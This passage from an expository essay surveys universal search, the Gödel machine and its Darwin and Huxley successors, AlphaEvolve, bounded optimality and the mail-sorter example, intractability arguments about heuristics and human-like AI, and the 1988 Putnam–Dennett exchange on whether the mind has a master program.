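Hutter adds that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. Recognizing a face in a photograph is one example, because nobody has formally defined the task, so no program can be proved correct for it.

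### The Gödel machine

Hutter's algorithm always goes through proofs in the same order, even when that order suits the problem badly. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and its goal, such as maximizing expected total reward over its lifetime. The proof searcher uses a form of universal search to test short programs that generate proofs, until it finds a proof that switching to some new code now would lead to a better result than keeping the present code. The machine then switches to the new code.

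The test is strict because keeping the present code includes the chance of finding a better change later. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year life that could spend ten years building faster hardware. Suppose it now earns one unit of reward a year, would earn nothing while building, and would earn two units a year afterwards. Building the hardware is worth 90 × 2 = 180 units, against 100 for doing nothing. But if one more year of searching with the present code would find a plan that triples the reward, also after ten years of building, keeping that code is worth 1 + 89 × 3 = 268. The machine then cannot prove the first plan is better, so it continues searching.

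By Gödel's theorem, some useful changes cannot be proved useful from the machine's axioms. Many others have proofs that are too long to find in time. Schmidhuber was not worried, because if a change has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". This is the weakest step in his argument, because engineers often adopt changes without proof after trying them and seeing better results.

### Schmidhuber's claims about heuristic AI

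In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber wrote that AI researchers had paid little attention to the theory of prediction because most of them ignored theoretical computer science and associated the theory with excessive computation. He added that its most general methods were incomputable, so researchers often turned to methods with little theoretical basis that at least seemed feasible for limited purposes. His account is evidence that something like the argument from uncomputability influenced the field, but he was an opponent of that argument and named nobody who reasoned this way.

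Schmidhuber claimed that a "new" AI was abandoning the mostly heuristic or non-general approaches of earlier decades. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he wrote that universal problem solvers provided "a new, rigorous foundation for the previously largely heuristic field". But he admitted in the same paper that these methods were "not (yet) practically feasible" and that no practical Gödel machine existed. He then turned to recurrent neural networks, which he called less universal but more feasible. In 2003 he had already conceded that one could see the optimality of Levin's and Hutter's searches as "academic exercises".

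Schmidhuber (2010), in *The new AI is general and mathematically rigorous*, described two convincing ways to do AI research. One is to build a machine that does something impressive for the first time, such as beating the best human Go player, using heuristics if necessary. The other is to prove that an algorithm is optimal for an important class of problems. He preferred proofs because theorems last, while next year's better heuristics will replace this year's.

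Events have supported both halves of this comparison. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It used trained neural networks to guide a search and had no proof of optimality. The following year, a successor beat that version by 100 games to none. Levin's and Hutter's theorems still hold, but AI builders have not come to rely on them as a foundation. Schmidhuber had expected any great advance around 2015 to involve universal learning algorithms and a search like the Gödel machine's, but the main advances of those years came from training neural networks.

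### Reusing earlier solutions

Universal search is slow partly because it starts every search from nothing. As Chedid recalls, Solomonoff argued in 1985 that people do not work this way, and that a machine should build new solutions out of old ones. Suppose that a solution has five parts of 200 bits each. Searching for it from scratch brings a slowdown of 2^1000. If the machine has stored 1,000 earlier solutions and all five parts are among them, ten bits are enough to name each part. The whole solution then takes 50 bits, and the machine described above would need about a second to find a solver that runs in 1,000 steps.

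The shares of computing time do not have to depend on program length. If each program p gets a share P(p), the bound becomes t / P(p). A 100-bit program normally has a share of about 10^(−30). If some source of knowledge raises this to 1/1,000, the search takes at most a million steps instead of 40 million years.

Schmidhuber and his colleagues tried this in the 1990s with adaptive Levin search, which raises the share of search time given to any program that has just solved a problem. His later Optimal Ordered Problem Solver stores successful programs permanently and lets new programs use or edit them. It spends half its time on programs that begin with its latest solution and half on programs that start from scratch, so a useless history of earlier solutions can slow it by only about a factor of two.

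He first trained this system to write a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days, the system found a program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The program worked for any number of disks, including 30, for which the solution has over a billion moves.

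In the experiment, universal search did learn from experience. But a programming student can write a solver for this puzzle in a few lines, and Schmidhuber had chosen the system's starting instructions, some of which were specific to the task.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement of proof because, they argue, most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved to be improvements. For example, giving a programming assistant a tool for running tests might help or confuse it. Their system makes the change and measures the result.

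It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each round has three steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
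3. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agents did much better than the first one:

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairing faults in real Python projects) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages), the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
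| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the best agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the best agent from the Polyglot run | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% shows that a search of this kind can inflate scores, since it picks agents partly because they were lucky on the tasks it used. The SWE-bench scores also come from a selection of at most 200 tasks, so the true gain there may be somewhat smaller. The improvement with a different language model and the improvements on the other benchmark are better evidence that the changes are generally useful, although the last one is small.

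Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improvements could not help produce further ones, and progress soon slowed. Another version had no archive and always built on its latest version, and its progress was also worse. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only the current best would have discarded them.

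The changes were ordinary engineering. The system learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a language model choose the best one. Its best agents matched or beat openly available agents that people had designed, but not the leading private ones.

The system is much more limited than Schmidhuber's design. It could not change the language model, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred large fees for using the model. The method also assumes that agents better at coding tasks are better at improving themselves.

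### Later systems

Wenyi Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, questioned that last assumption with the Huxley-Gödel Machine in late 2025. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the system guides its search by the success of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent that scores 30% but whose descendants reach 50% can therefore be a better parent than one that scores 40% and whose descendants score no higher. The system uses the clade's results to estimate how a change will affect everything that comes after it, which the original Gödel machine tried to prove.

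Other researchers have made more of the system modifiable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The agents in *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) share experience. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also uses Gödel's name.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, improves programs other than itself. People supply a starting program and another that scores candidates. Language models then propose changes, and the system keeps a varied collection of good candidates to build on. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. Anyone can confirm this with algebra. The result is a small advance on matrix multiplication, the problem Hutter had used as his example, and it came from trained models proposing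 changes rather than from a list of all proofs.

| Method | Source of candidates | Test for accepting one | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal search | All programs, shorter ones favoured | Quick check of the answer | At most 2^l times as slow as any solver of l bits |
| Hutter's algorithm | All proofs, shorter ones first | Proof of correctness and speed | About 5 times the best provable time limit, plus huge extra costs |
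| Gödel machine | Programs that generate proofs | Proof that the change is worth making now | No provably better course, given its axioms |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model editing earlier agents | Scores on coding tasks | None |
| AlphaEvolve | Language models editing earlier programs | A scoring program that people write | None on the time needed |

Like universal search, the newer systems generate programs in a language that can express any computation and keep those that pass a test. But instead of favoring short programs, they use what a language model has learned about which programs are likely to work, which makes the search far shorter. For a program of 16,000 bits, about what an engineer writes in a day, plain universal search could take 2^16,000 times as long as running the program. By comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine made its gains with 80 new agents.

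Computing time is therefore enough to explain why practitioners turned to heuristics, even on problems where a universal method is computable. A defender of the argument from uncomputability can fall back on reading (4), that a general method exists but is too slow to use, which is plainly true of plain universal search. But reading (4) justifies ad hoc methods only if no method that is fast enough to use has a wide scope, and AlphaEvolve is a counterexample. Google DeepMind also used it to improve job scheduling in Google's data centres, which the company says recovers 0.7% of its computing resources worldwide. People had to write a new scoring program for each task, but the search method was the same.

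Builders can combine a guarantee with a heuristic by giving half the computing time to a learned or hand-written method and half to plain universal search. The heuristic would take at most twice as long as it would alone, and Levin's bound would still hold with an extra factor of two. But for any solver longer than about 100 bits, universal search would finish millions of years too late, so it makes sense to give its half of the time to the heuristic as well.

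## Bounded optimality, or choosing a method by its results at a given cost

Anyone who gives up on universal search because it is too slow still has to choose among faster methods, and the argument from uncomputability provides no way to choose except by seeing what works. Some researchers reject both ideals that nobody can run and engineering without theory, and instead include the time and memory that computing takes in their theory. The most developed result is bounded optimality, the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment.

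### Deciding when to stop thinking

Herbert Simon, one of the designers of the Logic Theorist, objected that economists' models did not account for the limited time and reasoning power of real people and firms. He studied satisficing, which means choosing the first option found that meets a preset standard, called the aspiration level.

Suppose that someone is selling a car. One offer arrives each day, equally likely to be any amount up to £10,000, and each day of waiting costs £200. With an offer of £a in hand, the expected gain from one more offer is

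(10,000 − a)² / 20,000.

This equals £200 when a is 8,000, so the seller should accept the first offer of at least £8,000. This use of Simon conflicts with *Embodied Heuristics*, which argues that he wanted to study how people actually decide when they do not know the probabilities, and that economists later reinterpreted his work as optimization under constraints.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same kind of comparison to thinking itself, which is called metareasoning:

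value of a computation = expected value of the action chosen after it − value of the action preferred now − cost of the time.

Suppose a chess program estimates that its preferred move has a 60% chance of winning and another move has 55%. Ten more seconds of search have a one in five chance of showing that the other move actually has a 70% chance, and will otherwise leave the choice unchanged. The expected gain from searching is 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points. The program should keep searching if using ten seconds of its clock time lowers its chance of winning by one point, but should move if it lowers that chance by three.

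But working out the value of a computation also takes time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* points out that choosing the best series of computations is often harder than the original decision. Russell and Wefald computed some of the estimates in advance, which made metareasoning fast enough to be useful, but they had no guarantee that their approximations were the best available.

### From actions to programs

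Russell and Subramanian's solution was to optimize the program instead of each decision. They defined a bounded-optimal program for a machine M and a set of environments E as

l_opt = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

V is the program's expected utility, averaged over the environments according to their probabilities. The designer can optimize the program beforehand, so its individual steps don't have to be justified while it runs.

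A chess program that searched every line to the end would choose perfect moves but lose every serious game by running out of time. Those losses count under the definition, because V depends on what the program does while the clock is running. Russell and Subramanian distinguish computable behaviors, which some program eventually produces, from the far smaller set of feasible behaviors, which some program on the given machine produces in time to be useful.

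A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 67 million bits, so it has about 2^67,000,000 possible programs. This number is finite, so at least one of the programs has the best expected results in tournament chess. A real program can therefore meet the standard of bounded optimality, unlike AIXI's.

Russell and Subramanian accepted that the best program may be "neither elegant nor illuminating". It could be a bundle of tricks that work only for chess. But those tricks would be justified because no other program on the same machine does better, not because some other ideal is uncomputable.

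### The mail sorter

Their main example is a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading the postcodes. It has to sort each letter before the next one arrives, and it can't predict when that will be. The machine has several reading procedures, some faster and some more accurate. It runs a chosen sequence of them and, when the next letter arrives, uses the most accurate answer it has.

Suppose a quick procedure takes one second and is right 50% of the time, while a slow one takes four seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds.

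| Program | Calculation | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.9 × 50% | 45% |
| Slow only | 0.6 × 90% | 54% |
| Quick, then slow | 0.4 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% | 65% |

In the last row, the next letter arrives between one and five seconds 40% of the time, when only the quick answer is ready, and after five seconds 50% of the time.

Running a less accurate procedure after a more accurate one wastes time, so the designer need only consider sequences in which accuracy increases. With 40 procedures, there are still about a trillion of these. Russell and Subramanian used dynamic programming, which builds the best long sequences from the best shorter ones. For n procedures with a total running time of L, this takes on the order of n² · L steps, or about 1.3 million when the procedures take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds.

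They tested the method in a simulation with 40 neural networks that had these running times, assuming that a network running for t seconds has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t). The best sequence and the best single network both reached their highest scores at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7% higher, mainly because it rejected fewer letters as unreadable. Its advantage grew as letters arrived more irregularly. The gain required no extra computing power, but because the accuracy curve was an assumption, we can't infer from the simulation how much a real sorting office would gain.

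Their theory also covers procedures learned from examples. If every learned procedure is within 2 percentage points of the best one with the same running time, and every accuracy estimate is within 1 point of the truth, the resulting program is at most 4 points worse than the bounded-optimal one.

### Why they weakened the aim

Strict bounded optimality depends on details that rarely matter. Replacing one machine instruction with a slightly faster one can change which program is best. Computer scientists avoid this problem when they compare algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian did something similar. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant k such that

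V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every n above some threshold. V* is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. In other words, the program may need a faster machine to match its rivals, but the necessary speed-up does not grow with the difficulty of the problem.

This weaker aim made a more general result possible. Suppose the designer of the mail sorter doesn't know how often letters will arrive. The quick procedure would be best for a deadline of one or two seconds, and the slow one for a deadline of four. The designer can run the best choice for each deadline in turn: quick, quick, slow. On the original machine, the slow answer is ready after six seconds, because the quick procedure runs twice first. On a machine four times as fast, the quick answer is ready after a quarter of a second and the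 slow one after a second and a half, which is sooner than any program could produce them on the original machine.

Russell and Subramanian proved that programs built in this way, with each deadline double the last, are asymptotically bounded-optimal for a family of time pressures at once. Working in doubling rounds adds a factor of about four, as it did in universal search. But universal search also has the factor 2^l, and a constant of that size would make the guarantee useless. Russell and Subramanian said they would be content with an asymptotic guarantee only if the constant k were not enormous.

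### Resource-rational analysis

Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman introduced a psychological version of these ideas in 2015 under the name of resource-rational analysis, and Lieder and Griffiths set it out more fully in 2020. They look for the mental strategy with the highest

expected value of the resulting decisions − cost of the time and effort,

among the strategies that a human mind can carry out, and then compare its predictions with what people do.

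Edward Vul and colleagues showed in 2014 that a very crude strategy can be the best one. Suppose somebody has to choose between two options, and the probability that the left one is right could be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody who knew this probability and used it perfectly would be right 75% of the time. Somebody who imagines a single outcome, drawn according to that probability, and acts on it is right 67% of the time. Imagining three outcomes and following the majority raises this to only 70%. If imagining an outcome takes as long as acting, somebody who imagines one outcome per decision can make two decisions in the time that somebody who imagines three makes one.

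Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested the approach on anchoring, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to stay too close to their first guess. They controlled what participants knew about the quantities, let them take as long as they liked, and varied the penalties for time and error separately. In both experiments, participants moved further from their first guess when the penalty for error was higher, and less far when the penalty for time was higher. This fits the theory, but people who simply tried harder when errors were penalized more would show the same pattern, so the direction of the effect is weak evidence that people make the best possible trade-off.

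### Finding the best program

The obvious objection to bounded optimality is that somebody has to find the program. If the machine is finite and there are a limited number of environments, all of which the designer can simulate, the search is computable, because the designer could in principle test every program. But there are 2^67,000,000 candidates, so the obstacle is the one in reading (4), that a general method exists but takes too much computation.

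Finding the best sequence can be hard even for the mail sorter. The calculation above is fast because the running times are small whole numbers. John Binder showed that finding the best sequence may take exponentially many look-ups if a method can only look up the probability of an arrival by a given time, one value at a time. Good approximations can still be computed in reasonable time for the mail sorter, but Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs. They thought it would be necessary to rely heavily on learning.

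The definition also requires the probabilities of the environments. If letters arrived exactly 4.5 seconds apart, the slow procedure alone would sort 90% correctly, while the best sequence in the table would sort only 50% correctly. Universal programs remove the dependence on arrival times, but a designer who trains the reading procedures on neat handwriting may still get poor results with untidy letters. Ad hoc methods have the same weakness, since a method that works where it was developed may fail when conditions change.

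So bounded optimality defines engineers' goal more precisely than it defines how to reach it. It is most useful for choosing among a limited set of components whose use of computing resources can be measured, as in the mail sorter.

### Heuristics for intractable problems

A defender of ad hoc methods might reply that heuristics avoid the difficulty altogether because they take little computation. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, criticized a version of this idea in cognitive science. Supporters of a theory in which people solve an intractable problem often add that people do so with a heuristic.

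Suppose a theory makes up two claims, that delivery drivers find the shortest route and that they do so by always driving to the nearest stop they have not yet visited. On some maps this rule gives a longer route, so the two claims predict different behavior. The rule cannot explain how drivers find the shortest route on those maps, because it solves a different problem.

Any fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must fail in infinitely many cases, on the usual assumption that no fast method solves every case of such a problem. If the heuristic failed in only finitely many cases, one could list them in a table with their correct answers and use the heuristic for everything else. Looking up an answer in a fixed table takes a limited time, so the combined program would solve every case quickly, which contradicts the assumption.

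Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, considered the related defence that people only behave as if they made the ideal calculation. The difficulty remains when the behaviour itself is intractable, because if no fast procedure can produce the right answers in general, no fast process in the brain can either.

The argument is sound as a criticism of explanations, but it matters less to engineers, who want good routes and don't need to claim they are the shortest. A heuristic that fails in infinitely many cases can also still be failing in only a tiny share of them. But engineers cannot claim to have solved the original problem because a heuristic is fast. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham recommend revising the description of the problem until it is tractable, which is close to what Bylander did for planning.

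### The cost of a good set of heuristics

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer holds that the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, each suited to certain environments. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes these heuristics as having rules for searching, stopping and deciding. For example, someone guessing which of two cities is larger might check in order whether each has an airport, a university and so on, stop at the first feature that only one city has, and choose that city.

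Every such heuristic is easy to run. But 20 clues can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, as many as there are routes for the driver with 20 stops, and a toolbox also needs a way to choose which heuristic to use. Maria Otworowska and colleagues found in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018) that adapting a toolbox to its environment is itself intractable in general, whether through learning or evolution.

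A Radboud University press release, *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017), suggested that the work would open up research on how brains and environments evolve together. A later paper, *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, found that assuming such joint evolution does not make the problem tractable, and concluded that a process guaranteeing even minimal rationality would need astronomical resources. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) raises the same difficulty for resource-rational analysis and for the theory that the mind consists of many specialized modules.

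These results weaken premise 3 of the argument from uncomputability, that methods built for a single task run and can be seen to work. Running one heuristic may take little computation, but finding a good collection of them takes a lot. However, the results concern guarantees over a wide range of possible environments, so evolution or a team of engineers could still find a good toolbox for the environment they face, even if their search method would not work in every other environment.

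### A proof that human-like AI cannot be learned

The strongest conclusion from intractability is a pessimistic one. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with error-free examples of situations and of how people behave in them. She may use any learning method, present or future, and has to find a program of at most K bits that imitates people slightly better than chance:

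Pr[the program's behavior in situation s is human-like] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviors and B_s is the set of behaviors people might show in situation s, so the fraction is the chance that a behavior chosen at random would be human-like. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the descriptions of situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The learning method does not have to succeed every time.

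The proof starts from another problem, in which a solver can draw labelled examples from an unknown source. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the solver has to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara had proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. The solver can then:

1. run her method on examples from the unknown source;
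2. test the resulting program on fresh examples;
3. repeat this several times and keep the best program;
4. answer "predictable" if that program clearly beats chance, and "unpredictable" otherwise.

This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so her method cannot exist.

They infer that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human-like until somebody tests them rigorously. They also reject building human-like intelligence piece by piece. If engineers could feasibly build and combine all the parts, they could feasibly build the whole, which the theorem is supposed to rule out. Their conclusion is therefore the opposite of the one drawn from uncomputability, because their proof, if it worked, would count against a collection of ad hoc programs as much as against a single general one.

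### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof starts with examples from human behavior, but that step 1 gives the learning method examples from an arbitrary source. A method that learns from human behavior might fail on those. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn from every source, which computer scientists already knew.

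Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behavior with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the same proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, though programs have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average.

Van Rooij and her colleagues limit the sources to those from which a fast program could draw examples. Guerzhoy answers that this still allows many sources unlike people, such as one whose labels come from a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to predict. Van Rooij and her colleagues call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty because they gave Dr. Ingenia such favourable conditions, but requiring her method to cope with any source may make her task harder than the real one.

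The theorem's very low standard strengthens this objection. Suppose every situation offers two behaviors, only one of them human-like, and one situation in a hundred involves a driver facing a red light. A program that answers "stop" at red lights and tosses a coin everywhere else beats chance by about half a percentage point. If red lights still make up one in a hundred situations as the descriptions get longer, this trivial program meets the standard. The theorem therefore cannot hold for human behavior of this kind, although imitating people closely might still be intractable.

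Guerzhoy considers whether the proof could be repaired by appealing to people's ability to carry out algorithms, including some whose results are very hard to predict. But people usually do this with pen and paper, and data that included their intermediate steps might be much easier to learn from. Nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key missing from the data, but that would be a strange test of human-like AI. A successful proof would need a mathematical description of human behavior. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favor some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn quickly from photographs because their structure suits that kind of data, and a different structure might suit human behavior.

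Guerzhoy claims only that this proof leaves open whether human-like AI is feasible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue separately that it is impossible, dispute the evidence from rising benchmark scores. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they say that prominent tests are badly constructed or that their questions have leaked into the training data. Such faults can make a system look better than it is, but they do not establish the link between Hirahara's theorem and human behavior that the proof lacks.

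## Putnam and Dennett on one master program or many devices

Van Rooij and her colleagues based their pessimism on a theorem, but the Harvard philosopher Hilary Putnam had reached a similar conclusion without one in 1988. He argued that if intelligence has no single general method, AI researchers may never get far in simulating it, because they would have to copy too many separate devices. The argument from uncomputability also starts from the lack of a general method, but uses it to justify writing heuristics task by task.

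Putnam's essay appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, the Winter 1988 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The issue also contains a reply by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which Putnam answered in his endnotes.

### Evolution as a tinkerer

In *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, Putnam borrowed the biologist François Jacob's comparison of evolution to a tinkerer with a shop full of spare parts. The tinkerer works without a designer's blueprint, trying a bicycle wheel in some other machine, for example, to see if it works. Many of these experiments fail, and those that succeed leave organisms with a lot of arbitrary features. If evolution built the mind this way, human intelligence may consist of billions of small additions and have no overall program.

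According to Putnam, AI researchers had wavered between looking for a "Master Program" and accepting that AI is "one damned thing after another". On the second view, he wrote, the tinkerer could have thought of an astronomical number of things. He made an exception for relatively closed subjects such as theorem proving.

His conclusion depends heavily on that number. If each programmer could copy one device a day, a team of 10,000 would need 100 working days to copy a million devices, but 400 years to copy a billion. Nobody in 1988 knew whether either number of devices was close. He also assumes that people have to write the devices. Evolution produced them by variation and selection, a simple and very general procedure, although it took hundreds of millions of years.

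Putnam also described a symposium where a famous AI researcher said machines could now understand children's stories. Putnam knew the program, and pointed out that somebody had to revise it for each new story. The program met the standard in premise 3 of the argument from uncomputability, since it ran and its builders could see that it worked. But its success with one story was no evidence that it would work with the next.

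### Why Putnam doubted that there was a master program

Logicians had found rules that capture valid deduction. Putnam saw no such rules for induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. He went through the obvious candidates rather than relying on his 1963 proof against Carnap's inductive logic.

Scientists do not decide whether to accept a theory just by counting its successful predictions. They accepted general relativity after very few, and they may reject a theory with a vast number if a much simpler one makes the same predictions. Putnam thought that existing formal measures of simplicity did not help explain how scientists judge it. Scientists sometimes reject a successful theory that conflicts with their existing beliefs and sometimes revise the beliefs instead, and he knew of no precise rule for choosing.

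Generalizing from a sample also depends on background knowledge, though it looks easier. That knowledge is why we expect uranium atoms to behave the same way next year, but don't expect people to dress the same way a century from now.

Putnam took a harder case from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. As far as they knew, nobody who had ever entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. Suppose that Ukuk, an Inuit speaker from Alaska, is about to go in. Two generalizations with no known exceptions now conflict:

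- Nobody who enters Emerson Hall speaks Inuit.
- Nobody loses a language by entering a new place.

Goodman trusted the second generalization because it is better entrenched. Putnam took this to mean that it has more confirming instances of more kinds. He replied that as a child he had no idea how many instances either generalization had, yet he would never have expected Ukuk to forget Inuit on walking through the door. He suggested that people may be born inclined to believe some generalizations and not others.

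Induction also requires judging which things are alike. Knives don't all look alike, but people make them all to cut or stab, so a machine that groups them together has to attribute purposes to people. A Chihuahua and a Great Dane look different but belong to the same species because they can have fertile offspring. English speakers call both paper and pinkish-grey people "white", and they talk about opening doors and opening borders.

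These examples are strong evidence against any rule that only counts confirmed cases, but weaker evidence against general methods, because a learner might pick up the relevant similarities from experience. Putnam considered this possibility when he described two strategies for giving a machine background knowledge.

The first is to program in everything a well-informed person knows. Putnam thought that this would take generations, if anyone could do it, and that the result might be only a gigantic expert system, a program that answers specialist questions from stored knowledge. It probably could not detect when to discard part of that knowledge.

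The second strategy is to build a device that learns from people as a child does. Putnam thought only this project deserved the name "artificial intelligence". But a machine that learns from what people tell it has to understand their language, and the linguist Noam Chomsky held that children can learn a language only because they are born with many specialized abilities. If he was right, the second strategy may need the same huge stock of devices as the first.

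### Dennett's third possibility

In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, Dennett compared Putnam's choice with one Chomsky had offered in a debate at Tufts University in March 1978. Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked AI, while Roger Schank, who worked on language-understanding programs, and Winograd defended it. The critics concentrated on Schank's scheme for representing the miscellaneous everyday knowledge people use to interpret what they hear.

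Chomsky and Fodor began by calling this a conceptual mistake. Chomsky later granted that Schank might be right, and that human understanding might come from hundreds or thousands of improvised mechanisms working together. But he said psychology would then not be "interesting". He thought it could be interesting if it resembled physics, with a few deep laws, or if it had no laws at all, in which case he would rather read Jane Austen than Schank. Minsky replied that Chomsky had overlooked a third interesting possibility, that "psychology could turn out to be like engineering."

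Dennett called the three possibilities the mind as crystal, the mind as chaos and the mind as gadget. A gadget obeys no deep mathematical laws of its own, but one can still analyse it by asking what each part does and what resources it uses. It may combine elegant solutions with improvised ones. Dennett accused Putnam of treating the worst case, a gadget improvised throughout, as the only likely alternative to a Master Program. He found more hope in biology, where the chemistry of reproduction, for example, mixes elegance with improvisation.

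He also thought that Putnam had misdescribed the search for a Master Program. Logicist researchers were looking for a single language in which to store everything an agent knows, and a program that draws conclusions from it. A robot approaching a cliff would look up facts about cliffs, gravity and damage, and would have to deduce that it should stop before it reached the edge. If it stores only a few general facts, it must work out the same consequences at every cliff, but storing all the consequences would sacrifice the generality that logicists wanted.

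Dennett considered a related difficulty, the frame problem, to be AI's best contribution to philosophy. He described it as the problem of finding the right piece of knowledge at the right moment, and argued that philosophers had missed it because they cared more about certainty than speed. Bounded optimality also takes into account the time needed to find this knowledge.

Putnam left his text unchanged, but his note 10 brings the two positions closer. He wrote that even if evolution modified the mind an astronomical number of times, the successful changes might be partly hierarchical, and many principles might explain how the parts work together. This is close to Dennett's gadget, and it weakens Putnam's pessimism, because if a few hundred principles explain a billion devices, researchers may not have to copy the devices one at a time. Putnam also called the phrase "the mind as chaos" nonsense.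 If the mind looked chaotic when modelled as a computer, he wrote, that would show only that computer models are an unclear way to describe the brain.

### Proofs and track records

Dennett complained that philosophers treat AI projects like attempts to square the circle, as if somebody had proved them impossible. In note 8, Putnam denied having offered an "a priori" proof of impossibility, meaning one that does not depend on observation. His essay supports this denial, since he wrote only that AI "may never get very far" without a Master Program.

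The one piece of mathematics in Putnam's essay counts in AI's favor. He noted that a computer can reproduce the behavior of any physical system of limited size and duration to any chosen accuracy, as long as the laws of motion are continuous and the starting conditions stay within a finite range. The brain is such a system, so uncomputability was not his reason for doubting AI. But he considered it trivial that a computer can simulate the brain, since the same is true of any physical system. The result also doesn't show whether anyone could write the program.

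Seymour Papert's essay in the same issue of Daedalus gives an example of a genuine proof that readers stretched too far. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Minsky had proved limits on neural networks with a single layer. The simplest such network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold t. It cannot tell whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. With weights a and b, it would need

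a > t, b > t, 0 ≤ t and a + b ≤ t.

The first two conditions give a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, which contradicts the last condition.

Networks with more layers can do this task, and Papert described one that learned it in 2,232 training cycles. But many people read the book as a proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert admitted that the book had misleadingly suggested that single-layer networks were the heart of the approach, but he also blamed AI researchers' habit of looking for universal mechanisms and passing universal judgements on them. He preferred to ask what each mechanism was good for. For example, a small single-layer network can easily distinguish triangles from squares, but it takes a very large one to tell whether a figure is in one piece.

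Most of the other claims in the exchange rested on the field's record or on analogy. Putnam's doubts about induction came from the failure of the formulas people had tried. Both he and Dennett appealed to Jacob's tinkerer but drew opposite expectations from it, so the analogy can't settle how many devices the mind contains or how well organized they are.

Dennett proposed to distinguish real proofs of impossibility from failures of imagination by a simple rule, "Build it and see". He regarded most AI programs as thought experiments that have to run on a computer and can therefore disappoint the people who propose them. He pointed out that Douglas Lenat was already trying Putnam's first strategy. Lenat's Cyc project aimed to write millions of pieces of common sense into a single database, which was estimated to take one person several centuries. Dennett conceded that most leading AI researchers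 shared Putnam's low opinion of the project.

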